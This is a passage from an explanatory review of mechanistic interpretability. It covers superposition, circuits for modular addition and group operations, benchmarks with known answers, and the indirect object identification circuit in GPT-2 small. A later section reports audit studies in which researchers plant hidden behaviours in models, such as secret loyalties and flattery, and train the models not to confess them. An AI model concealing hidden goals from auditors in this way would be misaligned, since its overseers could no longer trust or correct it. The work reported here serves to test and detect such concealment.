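The first sum shrinks when the network represents a feature, and the second adds a penalty for interference whenever two directions are not perpendicular. In a linear network, the benefit of representing an extra feature never outweighs the added penalty. With a ReLU, however, the interference term becomes $\sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$ when a single feature is active with value 1, so directions that point away from each other add no penalty.

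Suppose there are five equally important features and two dimensions, with unit-length directions and no biases. If one randomly chosen feature has the value 1 and the others are zero, three arrangements compare as follows:

- **Two perpendicular directions** restore two features perfectly and ignore three, for an average squared error of $3/5 = 0.6$.
- **Two pairs of opposite directions** restore four features and ignore one, for an average of $1/5 = 0.2$.
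- **A pentagon** represents all five. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and the others −0.81, so an input of $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ comes back as $(1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31)$, with an error of 0.19.

The pentagon does slightly better, and a negative bias can improve it further by reducing the unwanted 0.31s. But it works poorly when features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the output is $(0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0)$, which is largest for feature 2, even though that feature is absent. Sharing dimensions therefore helps only if features seldom occur together. At 90% sparsity, exactly one feature is active in about 33% of inputs and two or more in only 8%, whereas at zero sparsity all five are always active.

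Elhage and colleagues trained a network on five features that differed in importance. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed separate triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Networks could also compute with features in superposition. One with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of up to 100 inputs, although computing a single absolute value normally takes two neurons.

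Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the main results from a draft of the paper using their own code, so the finding didn't depend on Anthropic's released notebooks or on one set of weights. But Redwood's researchers found that the boundaries between the regimes look quite different with other activation functions, so the exact sparsity thresholds may not apply to networks in general.

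### What the toy model assumes

If language models store features this way, then a researcher who wants to list a model's features must look for directions rather than neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggested either training models without superposition or recovering the directions from a trained model. In the toy networks, a penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss. Recovering the directions is a standard problem called sparse coding, which others later approached at scale by training sparse autoencoders on language models. Elhage and colleagues also anticipated two of the difficulties, that nobody knows how many directions to look for and that the dictionary of directions might need to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer.

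The experiments show that a small network will use superposition if its data consist of sparse features that outnumber its dimensions and its task is to preserve them. Applying this result to language models assumes that their activations are made of such features, and there are reasons to find that plausible. Language models contain information about people who appear less than once in a million words, and probably about more such people than they have neurons. The toy model also predicts that rarer features share neurons more, which fits the observation that an image classifier has more neurons with mixed responses in its later layers, where features are more specific. But the paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and expresses the most doubt about the geometry.

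The basic experiments also used independent features, unlike those in text. In experiments where two features always occurred together and the network had room for only one, it merged them into a single direction, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. A dictionary trained on those activations could at best recover the merged direction, because the network does not represent the two features separately.

Elhage and colleagues thought the most important practical question was how to control whether superposition occurs. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes one way to do this in toy networks with 1,000 features. Changing the weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, changes how many features the network represents. The pattern held across several network sizes.

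### Addition on a circle

Researchers who train a network on arithmetic know only the right answers and have to discover the network's method, unlike in toy models of superposition, where they choose the features and study how the network stores them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and soon got all of these right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

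The method that the network had learned treats numbers as angles. For a modulus $P$ and a whole number $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/P$. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. The middle of the network combines them using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last step gives every candidate answer $c$ the score

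$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

Since $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers for each $c$, the output weights can compute this step as a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $P$. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

With $P = 7$, for example, $5 + 4 = 9$ leaves a remainder of 2. For $k = 1$ each number is a step of 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their sum, 462.9°, is the same angle as 102.9°, which is where 2 sits. The scores are:

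| Candidate answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but adding another increases the margin over the wrong ones. The larger margin matters much more when the modulus is 113, because the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.9985. The network used five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the wrong answers that score highest are different for each one.

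Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they kept only the components of the scores at those frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been noise. When they instead removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

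Knowing the circuit also let the researchers track how it formed. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. The circuit grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. That performance jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) developed this account, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. But both measurements require knowing the final circuit, so they help explain a sudden change after the fact and don't predict when one will happen.

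The release consisted of an annotated notebook with the code and saved checkpoints. As with superposition, the main result does not depend on those files. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) analytically derived a trigonometric solution for an even simpler network, which also grokked.

### The clock and the pizza

The identities multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$, and ordinary neurons are bad at multiplying their inputs. Attention can do it, because an attention weight that depends on one token scales the vector copied from another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without that ability by training a standard one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, along with a variant whose attention weights were constant. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. The standard network used the method that Nanda and colleagues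 had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while the variant used a different method.

Constant attention can only average the two vectors. The midpoint of the points for $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

It lies at half the angle the network needs, or directly opposite if the factor in front is negative. Doubling the angle fixes both problems, since opposite directions coincide when doubled. Neurons can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The score for $c$ then becomes

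$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm, because the network works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in.

The extra factor makes some sums harder than others. Both $5+4$ and $6+3$ equal 2 modulo 7, and at $k=1$ the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both. The Pizza score is 0.90 for $5+4$ but only 0.22 for $6+3$, because 6 and 3 lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are thin. Another frequency can make up for this. At $k=2$, the score for $6+3$ is 0.90.

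This gave the two accounts different predictions, which Zhong and colleagues tested. In the network with constant attention, the score of the right answer did depend on $a-b$. When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. With a single circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain values of $a-b$. With three circles, it got 91.4% right.

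Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention ranging from fully constant to fully learned. Networks of width 128 switched clearly from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others embedded the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind these embeddings for future work.

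None of this overturns the account that Nanda and colleagues gave of their own network. They had checked other seeds, depths and moduli, with broadly similar results, but all of these networks used ordinary attention, which turned out to be the deciding factor. The evidence supported the claim that transformers like this one add by the Clock method, which is easy to misremember as a claim about neural networks in general.

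Whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms depends on the level of description, since both put numbers on circles and favour the $c$ that maximises $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. As its title indicates, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract description of how networks do the task. Such a description could be correct and still leave out whether a network's scores depend on $a-b$, which we need to know to predict which sums the network will get wrong when damaged.

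### Two explanations of one network

Modular addition is the simplest of a family of tasks that involve combining operations in a group. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group called $S_5$, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine the elements of such groups. Their explanation used representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. They proposed that the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and scores each candidate $c$ by

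$$\text{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which is what one gets when $c = ab$. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case.

For a network trained on $S_5$, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. One is a single number that records whether a shuffle is odd or even, and the other consists of 4×4 matrices. Deleting the product of the 4×4 matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks on $S_5$ with different seeds. They concluded that all their networks used the same general method, but that the type and number of representations learned varied from seed to seed.

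In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up exactly for $S_5$ and $S_6$, the groups of shuffles of five and six cards, and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the inputs to individual neurons took only a few distinct values, depending on which coset a shuffle belonged to. A coset is a class such as "all shuffles that move the first card to place 3".

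One of their examples shows how a network could use this. Suppose it has to determine whether two shuffles together move the card in place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some place $j$, and the second moves the card in some place $j'$ to place 5, so the answer is yes exactly when $j = j'$. A neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first shuffle as $j$ runs from 1 to 5, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the second as $j'$ does. The two contributions cancel only if the places match. A ReLU loses the negative sums, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. There are 25 such questions for five cards, and their answers identify the combined shuffle without multiplying matrices.

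Most of the earlier tests could not distinguish between these explanations. A function that depends only on where one card goes is also a combination of the entries of the 4×4 matrices, plus a constant. Under either account, then, the matrices would explain much of the variation, and deleting their components would severely damage the network's performance. The small number of distinct values favoured the coset account, since the matrix account did not predict it. Stander and colleagues also ran causal experiments on their proposed circuit, but the disagreement left them wary. They found it "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions", even for a problem this well understood.

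Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The 4×4 matrices for $S_5$ permute a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A neuron's input from a shuffle $x$ has the form

$$b^T \rho(x)\, a$$

where $b$ is one of the five vectors and $a$ is a fixed one. Since $\rho(x)$ only swaps the five vectors among themselves, this expression can take at most five values. It is built from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues said, and it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues said. The network has neurons for every pair of vectors from the set, and together their outputs favour the right answer.

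They also needed a stricter test, since nobody knew the correct explanation in advance, as one does for a network compiled from a known program. They wrote a program that takes the weights and an explanation and computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A false explanation can weaken this guarantee but cannot inflate it. Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful in this test only if it gives a good guarantee faster. With their explanation, the program ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on $S_5$. With only the earlier explanations, they could not obtain a useful guarantee with less computation than trying every pair.

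That is the best evidence so far in the dispute, and it favours combining the two original accounts over accepting either alone. Wu and colleagues describe their work as a step towards unifying them. For the other 55% of networks, a weak guarantee could mean that the explanation is incomplete or only that the proof is too loose.

Each team in this dispute could train its own networks, because the claims were about every network that the training recipe produces. In the dispute over Othello-GPT, by contrast, it mattered that both teams analysed the same weights.

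### From toy networks to language models

The induction head is the best-supported case of a mechanism from toy transformers that also appears in language models. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda said that researchers had found induction heads in every transformer they had looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters. He called this the main evidence on whether such findings hold in larger models, but was unsure how far they do in general.

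Superposition has had the most influence, but the evidence for it is less clear. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders were extracting features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. This shows that the method the toy model suggested can be run at scale. It is weaker evidence that large models store features in superposition, because a sparse autoencoder will produce a dictionary whether or not the model does.

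The arithmetic papers ran no comparable test. Nanda and colleagues pointed out that their network solves one task with one circuit, while larger models have many circuits for harder tasks, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work. Chughtai and colleagues did not study larger models either, though they hoped that real tasks might have a "periodic table" of features, with each network using some of them. If so, small networks could help identify these features, but researchers would still have to examine each large model to learn which ones it uses.

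## Networks with a known answer, used to grade methods

The dispute over the $S_5$ networks was hard to settle because there was no known answer to check either side against. Almost every trained network has this problem. Patching only partly solves it, because different kinds of ablation give different results and a wrong circuit may pass. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, argue that a test for circuits should be trusted only after it has been shown to distinguish true circuits from false ones, which requires networks whose circuits are already known. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compare developing methods without such networks to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

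Several groups have released networks to fill this gap, but how much is known about them varies a lot. In some, a program set every weight, while in others all that is known for certain is a behaviour the model was trained to show, such as favouring Italian food.

### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to operations transformers can perform. An instruction that acts on each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects some positions and averages over them becomes an attention head.

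One of Lindner and colleagues' examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It needs one variable that marks each "x" and another for the answer. On the input "x a c x" they take these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr works out which values each variable can take and gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. It then builds every instruction from a library of hand-designed components and arranges the components in layers. Here an MLP writes the marks and a head computes the fractions. If $s_j$ is the mark at position $j$, the head at position $i$ gives the same weight, $1/i$, to every position up to $i$, and so adds

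$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} s_j$$

The finished network has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with twelve dimensions holding the input and two holding the marks and the fractions. Anyone can run a circuit-finding method on the network and compare the result with the program.

Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, nothing is in superposition, and each variable keeps its own dimension in every layer, even if only one layer uses it. A method that looked at one dimension at a time would do well on them but probably badly on GPT-2. RASP also can't express components that only make some tokens more or less likely, which are common in real circuits. Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating a good score on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

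They also tried to make the networks more natural by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights fixed. The "x"-counting network still worked almost perfectly with six dimensions instead of 14. With eight, it kept the useful variables mostly separate, dropped unneeded inputs and stored the position numbers in overlapping directions, much as expected from the toy models of superposition.

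A compressed sorting network was nearly perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original compiled network gives each possible target position its own dimension, while the compressed one apparently encoded the position as a single number. Because the compressed network no longer sorted by exactly the method in the program, the program could no longer serve as the known answer for grading interpretability methods.

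### Training a network around a chosen circuit

Gupta and colleagues train the weights of a new transformer to implement a known circuit. They start from a compiled network and match each of its heads and MLPs to a counterpart in the new transformer, which also has spare heads. Both networks then process the same input, with one matched component's activation replaced by its activation on another input, and training penalises the new network whenever its output differs from the compiled network's. For example, if the input is "x a c x" and the MLP that marks each "x" gets its activation from "a a c a", the compiled network outputs 0 at every position, so the new one must do the same to avoid a penalty.

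This kind of training already existed, and it has a loophole. It never touches the spare components, which can end up doing part of the work, and Gupta and colleagues found that they did. Their version patches the spare components too and penalises any departure from the right answer. In the example, patching a spare head must leave the output at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The whole loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{match}} + \lambda L_{\text{spare}}$$

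with $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

InterpBench contains 86 networks with known circuits, all but one of which come from compiled programs. The exception contains a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The networks' weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. The listed circuits may still be slightly wrong, because replacing the activations of components outside them with zeros changes some outputs. Replacing those activations with their averages does not, and many researchers distrust the test with zeros anyway.

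Gupta and colleagues then graded five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over components ($p \approx 0.0004$). A randomly drawn ACDC score would be higher than a randomly drawn Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found the two methods about equally good.

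But part of ACDC's advantage may come from how the networks were made. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained until every patching test came out right. They call the benchmark a worst-case analysis because they reason that a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large ones. But a method that fails because of something peculiar to the small networks might still work on large ones.

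### A common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), graded methods on the same tasks and four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It also included one InterpBench-style network with a planted IOI circuit.

On the planted circuit, grading is simple. A method ranks all the connections in the network, and its score is the chance that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The four language models have no answer key, so MIB measures how well a circuit $C$ works by itself. Everything outside the circuit gets its activation from an altered prompt with a different answer. If $m$ is the number of points by which the original answer leads the altered one, the circuit's faithfulness is

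$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. To take invented numbers, if the full model's lead is 3, the fully patched model's is −1 and the circuit's is 2, then $f = 3/4$.

Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them, and take the area between the curve and 1:

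$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit. Zero is perfect. They also report the area under $f$ itself, which rewards circuits that favour the right answer even more strongly than the full model does.

Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If an activation would change from $a$ to $a'$, the estimated effect is

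$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This estimate can be far off when the slope changes between $a$ and $a'$, so a refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over several steps between them. One variant steps through the model's inputs and the other through its activations.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, IOI (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen, IOI (CMD, lower is better) |
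|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| With integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| With integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Across all tasks, attribution patching with integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average. On IOI, its CMD (lower is better) was between 0.01 and 0.04 for all four models, against about 0.7 for a random ranking. It did less well on hard science questions, scoring 0.22 on Llama, where plain attribution patching did better at 0.18.

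The rankings of methods on the planted circuit and on ordinary models don't match very well. Exact patching was the best method in the table on GPT-2 but worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that running it on fewer examples hurt its score, and that the effect of removing one connection may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many. Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervening on the model, tied with the best overall method on the planted circuit but did far worse on GPT-2. With only one planted network, it's hard to tell which results are more reliable.

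MIB also grades methods for locating a concept inside a model's activations. Suppose the model adds 17 and 25, which involves carrying a one. To test whether certain directions store the carry, a researcher replaces the values along them with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the directions do store it, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such edits that give the predicted output.

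The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the directions from examples of what the edits should do. For a city's continent in Gemma, it averaged 75% across layers, compared with 66% for choosing among individual dimensions of the activation, 64% for choosing among the features of a published SAE, and 48% for replacing the whole vector. SAE features were generally no better than the raw dimensions, which was disappointing because SAEs are meant to find better units.

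No method did better than chance on Gemma for the carry in addition. The methods may have failed, or Gemma may not add by carrying. Mueller and colleagues hypothesized that the model uses the schoolbook algorithm, but they had no known answer to check this against.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on MIB that was open to other teams. An ensemble that averaged four circuit-finding methods raised the area under $f$ for GPT-2 on IOI from the earlier overall winner's 1.85 to 2.43, but CMD stayed at 0.03. Another team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search, which raised the score for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%.

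Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods of this kind can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, because the method may learn the variable itself. The nonlinear probes used on Othello-GPT had the same weakness, but it is more worrying here because these scores come from interventions, which are supposed to be the stricter test.

### Board positions as an answer key for SAEs

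SAEs are also hard to grade because no one has a list of a language model's true features. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) got a partial list from board games. They used Othello-GPT and a chess model with the same architecture. The chess model had learned from 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. They trained and released more than 500 SAEs for each model.

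Their list for chess has an entry for every kind of piece on every square, which makes $8 \times 8 \times 12 = 768$ properties, plus strategic ones such as whether a piece is pinned. To score an SAE, they treat each feature as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds some threshold $t$. The score called coverage finds the best detector for each property $g$ in the list $G$ and averages the results:

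$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,t} F_1(f_i > t;\ g)$$

$F_1$ combines precision, the share of a detector's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases it finds. A feature that is on only when there is a knight on f3 and the king has castled has 100% precision for "knight on f3". If it is on in 40% of the positions with a knight on f3, its recall is 40% and $F_1 = 2 \times 1 \times 0.4 / 1.4 \approx 0.57$.

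A dictionary full of such specific features would score poorly on coverage, even though together they might describe the board very well. So Karvonen and colleagues added a second score, board reconstruction. They use 1,000 games to find every feature with at least 95% precision for some property, then try to rebuild the positions in 1,000 other games from those features alone.

They used the scores to test a new way of training SAEs. The usual penalty sums the feature activations, so it discourages large activations as well as numerous ones. The new method uses $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, so the penalty gradually approaches a count of the active features. It did about as well as a rival design that takes more computing power, on both the board scores and older measures.

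Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on what researchers think to list. In Othello, for example, an SAE that perfectly recovered the network's "mine" and "yours" directions would score badly against a list containing only "black" and "white" discs. The program that tracks the board gives the true state of the game, but researchers still have to guess how the network represents it.

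### Planted behaviours

Safety researchers often study questions that are less precisely defined than those about a circuit or a chess position, such as whether a chatbot secretly favours one country. To grade methods for answering them, they use model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular behaviour, and compare each method's findings with a description of that behaviour.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on sample conversations that display it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

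An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was hidden. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool had another model write many varied snippets of text for the target to continue. It raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations helped less. On the document-trained models with milder secrecy training, they raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the conversation-trained ones the rate stayed at about 34%. SAEs and the logit lens barely helped on any kind of model.

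The best tool's success rate also depended on the training recipe. It was above 80% on models trained on documents and much lower on those trained on conversations. However, Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the models for how strongly they showed their behaviours, so some recipes may just have produced more obvious behaviours.

There is also a more basic worry about these recipes. They take a finished chatbot and train it further on data that concentrates heavily on the planted behaviour, which researchers call narrow fine-tuning. Work reported in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests that this makes detection too easy. One subtracts the original model's activations $h_0$ from the fine-tuned model's $h_1$ and averages over many texts $x_n$:

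$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(h_1(x_n) - h_0(x_n)\big)$$

Adding a multiple of $\delta$ back while the model generates text is often enough to reveal the planted behaviour. A plausible explanation is that when every training example is about cakes, training doesn't penalise the model for favouring cakes all the time. In ordinary training, the model learns a behaviour alongside many others, so the behaviour would probably be more limited to relevant situations.

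### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this worry by planting the same three harmless behaviours in many different ways. In the first, the model treats eight false claims about baking as true, such as that the butter should be frozen. In the second, it favours Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and in the third, it brings up submarines in any military discussion.

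They used seven methods to plant each behaviour. Six are narrow fine-tuning on conversations, documents, or pairs of answers with one marked as better (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, which they call integrated DPO, they altered part of the preference data from the model's original training to fit the behaviour and reran that whole stage. They could do this only because the developers of OLMo 2 had published their entire training pipeline and data, not just the weights.

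Versions based on Google's Gemma 3 and some repeats brought the total to 61 organisms, all with about a billion parameters. Another 96 then came from distillation, in which a clean "student" model learns from conversations written by a "teacher" that has the behaviour. Teacher and student always had different base models.

A strong behaviour is easier to find than a weak one, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions of each behaviour were about equally strong. On 435 relevant prompts, the OLMo model with integrated training gave a false baking fact 30.6% of the time, favoured Italian food 11.5% of the time and mentioned submarines 80.5% of the time, compared with 3.2%, 3.0% and 20.7% for the original model. Nearly all the other OLMo versions came within six percentage points of the integrated ones. On unrelated prompts, the behaviours almost never appeared. Szablewski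 and colleagues excluded the document-trained submarine models from the main results because an AI investigator could sometimes guess the behaviour of the OLMo ones from ordinary outputs.

The methods tried on the organisms included activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), steering with $\delta$, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that works better in early layers. SAEs were also tried, but they gave so little usable signal that their results went into an appendix.

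Even at equal strength, how easily a method could find the behaviour depended heavily on how it had got there. The averages for activation oracles show how much:

| Organisms | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
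| Students of teachers with DPO fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest score for oracles and steering in almost every comparison, though the logit lens did better on the integrated Italian-food model. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods varied by behaviour and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. When Szablewski and colleagues regenerated the submarine data with a language model instead of using existing datasets, the behaviour generally became harder to find. Retraining the baking models with the data in a different order changed little, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the differences, although the baking behaviour was already hard to find.

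The results support only part of the case against narrow fine-tuning. If concentrated data were the whole problem, mixing in unrelated data should make the trained behaviour harder to find. Earlier work had found this effect with only a tenth as much unrelated data as fine-tuning data. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of each. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo, dilution made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

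They suggest that the unnatural style of the training data may be partly why the model organisms can be detected. A student model trained on text in its teacher's ordinary style would pick up the behaviour without the unnatural style. That fits the low scores for distilled models, but they haven't tested it directly.

### From planted behaviours to ordinary models

Integrated DPO is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice, but researchers still plant the habit deliberately. The method changes only one late stage of training, and Szablewski and colleagues expect habits from earlier stages to be harder to detect. Their 157 models are also small, and the planted behaviours are harmless. A large model that had learned to deceive might be easier or harder to interpret than these.

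The best results in the Lottery generally came from comparing a model organism with the model it started from. Someone worried about an ordinary model usually has no copy without the problem that is otherwise identical. Without that comparison, oracles and the logit lens generally did worse, and the differences between training methods changed. For the Italian-food models, oracle scores varied widely across versions with the comparison but were about the same without it.

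AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses is right, and the grader knows which one that is. Someone auditing an ordinary model would get ten guesses, perhaps all wrong, without knowing which, if any, was right. The 58% success rate also doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none. Running the agent on some unmodified models would help to measure this.

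A single score on a planted answer is therefore weak evidence about other models, whether the method passes or fails. Agreement between different kinds of test is stronger evidence. SAEs did poorly in MIB, AuditBench and the Lottery, which used different models and different answer keys and so are unlikely to share the same flaws. But all three measure whether an SAE can find something researchers had already specified, and many people use SAEs to look for things they hadn't thought of.

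## Small public language models: GPT-2 small and Pythia

GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, was trained on ordinary web pages, and nobody planted a circuit in it, so researchers can judge a proposed circuit only by doing more experiments on the model. Their most-studied circuit is the one for indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). IOI is the most-replicated task in this literature, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper presenting a software toolkit for finding circuits.

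### A circuit for choosing a name

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues made such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 points. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that is left.

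Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does something similar with 26 of its 144 attention heads. The main steps in the example are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, together with previous token heads, supply the same information by another route.
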